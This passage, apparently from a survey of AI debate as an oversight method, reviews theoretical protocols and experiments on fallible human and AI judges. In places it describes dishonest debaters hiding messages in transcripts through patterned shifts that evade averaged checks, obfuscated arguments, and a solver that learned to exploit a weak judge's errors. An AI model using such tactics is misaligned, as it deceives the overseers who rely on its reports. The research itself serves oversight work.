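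The theorem is about how much a transcript reveals. It shows that a debater can communicate other things even when the verdict is correct and each report is accurate, and that checking each report separately does not prevent this. It does not show that a judge would notice the hidden message, believe it or reach a wrong verdict, and the message could even be true and useful.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to the average error over the last W reports as well as to the error in a single report. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a constant shift does not, so the smallest shift the challenger can detect shrinks as 1/√W. In their theorem, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while a debater who uses a detectable shift wins less than 1 per cent of the time. Catching the largest shift that was safe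 under the old rules takes a window of about 256 reports, and catching a shift half that size takes about 1,024. The judge may have to check every report in the window. A debater could still avoid detection by shifting reports up and down in a prearranged pattern, because those shifts would also cancel out.

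## Debate protocols designed for judges who make errors

The models so far estimate how often a judge with certain weaknesses will be right. In much of the theoretical work on debate, researchers instead state assumptions about the judge and the debaters, then try to prove that honesty wins whatever the other side does. The proof usually has two parts. Completeness means that an honest debater can successfully defend a true claim, and soundness means that an honest opponent can defeat a false one. The guarantee depends on the assumptions, and one of the most doubtful is that people answer simple questions correctly.

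### A person as a random function

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) represents the human judge as a random function H. For any question x, H(x) is a probability distribution over answers, so the same person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A large checking procedure, M, puts many questions to H and combines the answers. M is typically a tree in which the top question branches into smaller questions, and these branch again until they are simple enough for a person to answer. These final questions are called leaves.

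Running M in full would be impractical, so a debate examines only part of the tree. The outcome is safe if the debate reaches the same answer as M would, and if M(H), the answer M reaches with real people at the leaves, is safe. Irving's post is about whether M(H) is safe.

As in the noise model, M can remove fresh noise by asking again. If a person answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right 98 per cent of the time. If the person is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and M has to work out the answer by asking other questions. For example, someone who is sure that the air bubble makes the water level fall when the ice cube melts might still know that the air weighs almost nothing.

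Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. More realistically, designers might have a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, and would need to protect it against systematic errors.

### A few errors in unknown places

Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Designers can hopefully deal with known errors in other ways. He then changes the rules of a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it:

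1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate their way down the tree.
3. If they reach a question that Bob's rule does not mark, the human answers it. If the rule does mark it, Bob can write any answer he likes.

Bob can defeat a false claim that depends on the human's mistakes by marking the questions the human gets wrong and supplying the right answers. He can also abuse this power by marking questions that the human answers correctly, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions Bob is allowed to mark. According to Irving, such an argument is also enough for her to win if both debaters have unlimited ability.

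Suppose Alice claims that a drug lowers blood pressure. She cites three clinical trials, three animal studies and three studies of patient records. The tree has nine leaves, and each leaf is the question of whether one study is sound and supports the claim. A kind of evidence supports the claim if at least two of its three studies do, and the claim holds if at least two of the three kinds of evidence support it. In this example, all nine studies support the claim.

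If the human wrongly rejects one trial, the other two still outvote it and the answer at the top stays the same. It flips only if at least four leaves are wrong, two in each of two groups. If μ gives the nine questions equal weight, Alice can win as long as ε is below 4/9. The human's mistakes reduce this margin because they add to the answers that Bob rewrites.

Suppose Alice instead claims that all nine reports are free of serious errors, which is also true. One wrong leaf flips the answer, so she loses whenever ε is at least 1/9. If each leaf is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, the tree gives the right answer for this claim only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for the claim that the drug works.

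These limits on ε assume that μ covers only the nine questions in the tree. If μ were spread evenly over 10,000 medical questions and ε were 1 per cent, Bob could mark 100 questions, including all nine, and Alice would lose even with the majority argument.

Irving discusses using either the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution that trained debaters bring to the human as μ. The two could be very different, because debaters may steer toward strange questions that people usually get wrong. Someone who is wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the questions in a debate. Designers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

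A rule that covers every possible question may also be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the main question. Whenever the debate reaches a leaf, Cliff decides whether to mark it, and resetting Cliff each time keeps the decisions consistent. To check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions, the designers test Cliff on questions sampled from μ. About 1,550 questions would be enough to distinguish a marking rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, and none of them needs a human answer. But Cliff has to work out a great deal before anyone knows where the debate will go.

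### How to choose the permitted error rate

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can test, but for many important questions, nobody has correct answers to compare with the human ones. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's interference. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, Bob could rewrite every relevant answer, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs.

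Irving replied to the question about ε with two suggestions. Where more effort produces better answers, designers could have a larger, more expert team spend longer on some of the questions, which would give some idea of the error rate. This requires knowing μ, which he admitted is hard. Alternatively, designers could raise ε until the AI system stopped making progress on the work they need, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. He wrote that this "isn't amazing" but that designers will probably have to set several safety parameters this way.

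An expert team would miss any mistakes it shares with the ordinary judges. Choosing ε by how much error the protocol can tolerate and still do useful work does not measure human error. If people are wrong about 3 per cent of questions and useful work stops at ε = 2 per cent, the guarantee does not apply, and the designers would have no way of noticing. His reply did not address the oracle example.

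### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Beth Barnes described one such failure, the obfuscated argument, in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater presents a very long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps are false. Both know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can only reply that there must be a flaw somewhere. Barnes could see no way to tell some of these arguments apart from honest ones.

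In the standard example, x is a 600-digit number formed by multiplying two random 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to choose one range to dispute, and Alice then divides that range again. If she halves the range each time, Bob has to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row, even knowing that the smaller factor is below the square root of x.

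In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. This gives up much of the efficiency of recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only the part of the argument they disagree about.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice is the prover and Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw.

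1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They break down that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the human can judge directly.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. In the last round, the human's answer determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the difference between Bob's estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its subclaims imply. Bob loses what Alice gains. She also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.

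Suppose Alice defends a false claim that is true only if ten subclaims are all true. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent if he expects exactly one of the ten to be false. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

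Alice could gain an advantage if she knew which subclaims were true, but Bob is assumed to have similar abilities and could use the same knowledge in his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can give estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth on average. To do this, he needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

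But Bob can give the same estimates when Alice's claim is true. If all ten subclaims hold, he is completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains 0.1 by exposing him. If each subclaim depends on ten more, he can spread the error again, and she gains 0.01.

Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρp, however the errors are related. (This ρ is not the correlation in the noise model.) When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this case with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the majority changes only if the answers for at least a quarter of those studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however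 many studies there are.

The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ each round, so that Alice's gain when she finally exposes Bob outweighs her earlier losses. If the tree has d levels, her argument is ρ-stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, this is 1/64, or about 0.0156. If she answers only 80 per cent of questions correctly, a good estimator can limit her average reward to about 0.0125. Designers could use her average reward to check whether training had worked.

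A true claim loses if Alice can support it only with unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol would otherwise let false claims through. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, since one bad step can ruin them, and the researchers suggest having software check the mathematical parts. It is still unknown how many important questions have stable arguments. The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, and the three researchers who found and corrected it are now co-authors.

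### Sensitive debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If her argument is too sensitive (its ρ is above an agreed limit), Bob can show this and she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. The debate continues with that subclaim until they reach one the human can check.

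Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 99 papers support a theory, and says that 66 of them do. At most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those 17 or more papers at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the theory, a single lie could change the result, and Bob would have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. With a limit of 4 on ρ, she loses for making such a sensitive argument, even if it is correct.

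Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even how likely each one is to be false. In a tree with d levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The figures below are for the example with nine studies, if Alice says yes to every leaf.

| | Majority at each level | All nine must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ρ at each level | 1.5 | 3 |
| Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one debate | 44% | 11% |
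| Debates needed for a 95% chance | 6 | 26 |

With only nine leaves, the human could just check them all, but debate saves work on larger trees. A three-level tree in which each claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims has 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 191 debates are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and soundness holds only on average over many questions. In sensitive debate, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask the human questions. Reliably finding a flaw then takes on the order of ρᵈ questions.

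However, the proofs assume that the human's answers at the leaves are correct. Suppose designers hold 191 debates and reject the claim if Alice loses any of them. If the human answers incorrectly at 1 per cent of leaves, an honest Alice with a true claim has about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least once. Taking the majority of three answers at each leaf would reduce this to less than 6 per cent if the errors were independent.

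A similar guarantee is possible without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single expert because they doubt that two debaters will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. One of their methods requires that the result stay the same if a small fraction of the human's answers are wrong. A false result must then involve many wrong answers, so spot checks are likely to find one. If at least 5 per cent must be wrong, checking 59 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The complete protocol also has to verify that the expert combined the answers correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks less sensitive to wrong answers by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

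### Whether training finds the winning strategy

All these proofs show that honest debaters have good strategies, but Lechner and colleagues point out that training may not find them. For example, the proof for prover-estimator debate shows that good estimates exist by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, so Bob has to learn good estimates in some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she is always trained against a strong estimator.

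Sensitive debate makes Bob's task easier, because an ordinary program can calculate how he should pick subclaims. Alice still has to learn, and she may rarely be penalized for lying. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a lie might make her lose only one debate in 64.

Lechner and colleagues also argue that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come more from what it has learned about the world than from its computing power, so they think learning should be central to the theory.

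In one of their examples, opposed debaters learn less well than cooperative ones. The debaters already know that the answer to every question but one is "no", and a single verdict would settle the remaining question. Cooperative debaters therefore make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, even if each minimises its worst-case avoidable losses. The proposer may lose half its debates on the questions with known answers, because it has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Repeatedly answering the remaining question at random doesn't make this worst case worse, so a proposer that considers only the worst case has no reason to stop. Real training methods don't usually minimise worst-case losses, so the example is more a warning about the objective than a prediction.

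### The errors these protocols cover

The protocols deal with different kinds of failure, and nobody has yet combined them into a single protocol proven to handle both human error and obfuscated arguments.

| Problem | Irving's marking rule | Prover-estimator and sensitive debate |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic errors on a few scattered questions | Covered if they make up at most ε of μ | Assumed away |
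| A whole topic that the judge gets wrong | Covered only if the topic makes up at most ε of μ | Assumed away |
| A flaw that neither debater can find | Not covered, because the debaters have unlimited ability | Covered, but true claims need stable arguments |
| The judge misunderstands how subclaims support a claim | Assumed away | Assumed away |

In prover-estimator and sensitive debate, the correct answer to a leaf is defined as the human's answer. If the human believes a falsehood at a leaf, as in the misled-judge model, training rewards Alice for agreeing with the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

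A stable argument can still fail if the judge's errors share a cause. If all nine studies of the drug use a statistical method that the judge misunderstands, the judge may get all nine leaves wrong, and requiring a majority gives no protection. Irving's rule would let Bob correct enough of these answers only if ε were at least 4/9 on those nine questions. But with ε that high, Bob could also defeat the same argument when the judge made no mistakes.

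The debaters may also cause the judge's errors. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, noted that tiredness tends to produce fairly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce predictable ones in a chosen direction. In a debate, Alice writes the subclaims and can choose wording that misleads the human judge. An error rate measured on questions written by someone else could be far lower than the judge's error rate in the debate.

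## How the assumptions fare with human and AI judges

The toy models and proofs assume that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, that replies expose mistakes, and that the judge's existing opinions don't decide the verdict. Only experiments can check whether this is true of real judges. Few experimenters set out to measure it directly, but their results often allow a rough estimate of how well the assumptions hold.

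### Whether the truth is easier to defend

The 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues provides one of the best estimates of the truth advantage. Nineteen people from New York University, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as experts and judges. The experts could read a science-fiction story and quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and quotations. Most people had got the questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story. Judges decided when to stop, but they lost points for each extra round.

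The accuracies given earlier, 84 per cent for debate and 74 per cent for consultancy, come from 154 debates and 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 was the expert, human judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

How often judges accepted correct and incorrect answers shows more clearly how well they could tell them apart. Human consultants who defended incorrect answers deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. If half of the consultancies were of this kind, an overall accuracy of 74 per cent means that judges accepted about 88 per cent of the correct answers. In the noise model, this gives

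Δ/σ = z(0.88) − z(0.40) = 1.18 + 0.25 = 1.43

| | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted in consultancy | about 88% | 74% |
| Incorrect answers accepted in consultancy | 40% | 13% |
| Δ/σ | 1.43 | 1.77 |
| Debate accuracy predicted from Δ/σ | 84% | 89% |
| Actual debate accuracy | 84% | 78% |

The truth was much easier to defend for both kinds of expert. With human experts, debate was as accurate as the model predicts for a judge who gets a second independent score and gains nothing from replies. The close match is partly luck, because there were fewer than 50 human consultancies of each kind, so the figure of 1.43 could be off by about 0.6 either way.

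The GPT-4 debates were less accurate than predicted. Chance may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters, and judges rated it worse at answering its opponent. It was also a poor liar, and a judge who questioned it could sometimes catch it in a lie or get it to argue for the other side.

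Michael and colleagues point out that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. They expect both trends to continue as AI systems improve, partly because of how judges went wrong. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would hide it better. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence that a more skilful one would find. But in 29 per cent of those debates, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, which looks like a blind spot that more skill on both sides might not remove.

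AI judges also find true answers easier to believe on average. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues held 512 debates between five AI debaters, in which each side gave only an opening argument. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones, and all five had a higher rating for correct answers. The gap did not clearly widen for stronger debaters, although it had in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

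Developers had trained the AI models in both studies to be honest, which may make them worse at lying. Some of the measured advantage could disappear if developers trained an expert to deceive. The advantage also depends on the questions. People who judged the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues were right only about half the time.

### Why an open consultant's mistakes can be convincing

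Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested an open consultant, which defended the answer it gave when asked directly. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. The consultant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The consultant was right on 88 per cent of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84 per cent of questions where the judge saw everything the consultant did, and 71 per cent of questions with images.

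The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In an open debate, where a second copy of the model defended the other answer, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers.

The truth advantage can be positive even though the result for consultancy seems to suggest that it is zero, because the right and wrong choices came from different questions. Suppose that eight questions in ten are easy and the consultant gets them right. On these, arguments for the correct answer score 6 on average and arguments for the incorrect one score 4. The other two are hard and the consultant gets them wrong. On these, arguments for the incorrect answer score 6 and arguments for the correct one score 5. The judge sees an average score of 6 for both the consultant's right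 choices and its wrong ones, although the truth advantage over all the questions is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that judges did worse against an open consultant that was wrong than against one assigned the wrong answer. They suggest a similar explanation, that an assigned consultant defends wrong answers on both easy and hard questions, while an open one does so only when it is mistaken.

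To measure Δ, researchers need arguments for both answers to the same questions, as in the Elo comparison. The open consultancy result instead shows what happens when an expert sincerely believes the wrong answer. If the expert's arguments for that answer convince the judge as well as usual, training will reinforce its mistakes. The toy models leave out this case because they assume that the expert knows the answer.

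Roger was not surprised by the finding. He told the researchers that he thinks of open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, which cannot catch the model's own mistakes. He had also noticed that the weaker judges were less accurate than they would have been if they had just trusted the consultant. His comment led the researchers to a bug in their code, which had used the weak judge's own answer, instead of the consultant's, to pick the consultant's side. Fixing the bug raised the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to about that of the consultant itself, which was better than in open debate.

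Roger most wanted to see a different experiment, in which researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and find out whether it learned to defend answers it believed to be false. Better still, they would add a small reward for bad answers, to check that honest behaviour was not just luck.

In the model, researchers could measure Δ by adding a bonus for defending a false answer. An expert that foresees none of the noise expects to earn Δ more by defending the truth, so it will start to lie when the bonus exceeds Δ. Researchers could train several consultants with different bonuses to see where this happens. An expert that foresaw some of the noise would switch gradually as the bonus rose, starting with the questions where the false answer was unusually easy to defend.

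### Whether replies help the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested the effect of replies by cutting their debates from three rounds to one. Their debaters wrote at the same time, so in a one-round debate neither had seen the other's argument. Judge accuracy did not change significantly. With these models and tasks, debate seems to have beaten consultancy mainly because the judge heard a case for each answer, as in the basic noise model. The researchers add that debaters might learn to use later rounds better if they were trained to win.

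Replies may matter more to human judges. Michael and colleagues examined debates in which the judge reached the wrong verdict. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, the judge stopped right after changing sides. These figures would be stronger evidence if we knew how many correct verdicts came after a single round.

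Elasky and colleagues studied a form of debate in which the first speech against a solution is already a reply to it. An AI system, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

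They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which gives little credit to a judge who approves everything. Suppose a judge approves a correct solutions and b incorrect ones, and rejects c correct ones. The F1 score for correct solutions is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The score for incorrect solutions uses the same formula with approval and rejection swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 is right 70 per cent of the time. The F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones is right 80 per cent of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

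The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles. They also read transcripts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
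| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and had no clear effect on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, mainly because the judge then did better in consultancy. Where debate helped, the judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same.

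Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a critic to be useful. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited, and neither held for the other two.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which both conditions held. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total s. The proposer's program assumed that any total of at least n was possible. A judge working without a critic tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1 and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge then worked through an example with three points and a total of 3, saw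 that the total has to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly noted that a program gave the wrong answer when n was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the table included a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Requiring the critic to be better than the judge is stricter than the noise model, in which an equally good critic with independent errors would help as much as a second score, raising accuracy from 69 to 76 per cent when d′ = 1. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and judge may have made many of the same mistakes, which would not be surprising for models from the same family. Alternatively, the judges may have combined the two opinions badly. The drop in their own checking supports this explanation.

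For the pairs that benefited, further replies added little. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. One good objection was enough on these tasks, but this doesn't show that replies are useless in general, because the critic's first message was itself a reply to the solution. It also doesn't show whether longer debates would be useful in training.

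To check whether debate's benefit came only from using more computing power, Elasky and colleagues also ran two independent consultants instead of one on the programming problems. This did not close the gap with debate for the larger Qwen pair, and it seems to have made the smaller pair's judge worse. But they did not assign the consultants opposite answers, so the test does not separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the debaters' replies to each other. The one-round debates of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects.

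Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs, the two conditions are a hypothesis. The conditions held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so some other ability might explain the difference.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues started with almost no opinion, because the debates were about fictional stories they had not read. In 91 per cent of debates, their initial probabilities were between 45 and 55 per cent. Judges of real-world questions will often already have a view.

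Carro and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with questions about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. In each subject, a judge could hold a true general belief or a false one, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question to which the false belief would suggest the wrong answer, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

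The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. On those figures, debate corrected at least 15 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, or 28 per cent. If it misled some who began with the right answer, it must have corrected an equal number on top of the 15. Carro and colleagues report that it corrected far more beliefs than it reversed.

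AI judges were given a true or false general belief through their instructions. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were very different from those for people.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate pushed this judge slightly further toward whatever it already believed. Belief bias would produce this effect, because a judge who hears both sides can always find an argument for its own view. Average accuracy over both groups hardly changed, so the effect isn't visible there.

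Consultancy moved both groups toward 50 per cent. A consultant with a randomly assigned side argues against the judge's answer about half the time. The figures in the table would result if it changed the judge's mind in about 39 per cent of those cases when the judge was right and 27 per cent when the judge was wrong, and had no effect otherwise. On that assumption, the consultant persuaded the judge more often when arguing for a false answer than for a true one, but each percentage is based on only about 50 cases and the difference could be chance.

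Other AI judges responded better to debate. All the judges from the main commercial developers became more accurate when given a true belief, and all but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did when given a false one. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 4 to 20 per cent, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 per cent. The most accurate of these judges was wrong four times out of five after the debate.

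Some of this may be role-play. The instructions told the judges to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if given good enough reasons, and a model may have trouble doing both. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no belief, the results were still mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

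Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, unlike the human participants or the judges in experiments with hidden texts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues similarly found that debate was better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, debate made little difference for moderately capable judges and lowered accuracy when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

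Adding judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority vote after a debate was right 54 per cent of the time with three judges and 56 per cent with seven. The designers had given most judges on a panel the same belief, true or false, so the majority vote usually preserved it. Confidence was more useful with human judges. Their verdicts were right 61 per cent of the time overall and 75 per cent of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28 per cent of verdicts were that confident.

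### Whether honesty earns more than lying

All these experiments report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to train honest experts. They imagine a protocol in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so the judge would be right at least as often. But the protocol provides no oversight, because the expert would be rewarded just as much for lying.

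They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. An expert defends the correct answer to a question, and the judge gives that answer a probability p_c. In a separate run, the expert defends the incorrect answer and the judge gives that one a probability p_i. Then

agent score difference = log p_c − log p_i

If the judge believes the honest expert with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is 0.29. These probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In a debate between identical experts who speak at the same time, they must add up to 1, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever expert we call honest. A judge who gives the correct answer 0.8 then gives the incorrect one 0.2, and the difference in log probability is 1.39.

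If we measure convincingness by the logarithm of the judge's probability, so that c_c is log p_c and c_i is log p_i, then the average agent score difference is the truth advantage, Δ. When this difference is positive, an expert that foresees none of the noise earns more by being honest. For the credulous judge in the square root of 3 example, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the difference is only 0.06.

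Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The experts were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some of which could use a calculator. To calculate the results, they replaced the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to 2(p_c − p_i), so the highest possible score is 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average gap between p_c and p_i |
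|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge answers alone, expert rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest, and the number of turns made no significant difference. A single one-sided argument, close to what Roger's expert would write in training, also rewarded honesty. But the incentive was no stronger than when the judge read no argument and the expert was rewarded for agreeing with the judge. The judge could already solve most of these problems. When the judge is wrong, rewarding agreement would teach the expert to repeat the mistake.

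Letting the judge ask questions greatly reduced the incentive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges sometimes exposed GPT-4 by questioning it, so the effect may be specific to weak AI judges. The experiment was small and its models are now old. The researchers got the experts to lie by instructing them to defend wrong answers, and an expert trained to deceive might lie more convincingly.

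An average agent score difference can hide blind spots, just as an average Δ can. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst values as well as the average. The agent score difference also omits σ, so it does not show how many verdicts training would require.

### Roger's forecasts about trained experts

In 2024, Roger estimated that if the experts were trained to be convincing, open consultancy would have a 0.7 probability of doing better than debate on QuALITY, the reading test with hidden texts, and a 0.5 probability on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used both sets of questions but did not train their experts, so their results do not show whether either forecast was right.

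*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges became more accurate when debaters had been trained by debating copies of themselves. This is encouraging for debate, but Roger's forecasts also require an expert trained to choose its own side.

The closest test so far is the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in which the solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The version without a critic is similar to open consultancy, because the solver chose its own answer and earned a reward when the judge approved. In that version, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the solver reached a higher peak accuracy on new problems and kept it for many more training steps.

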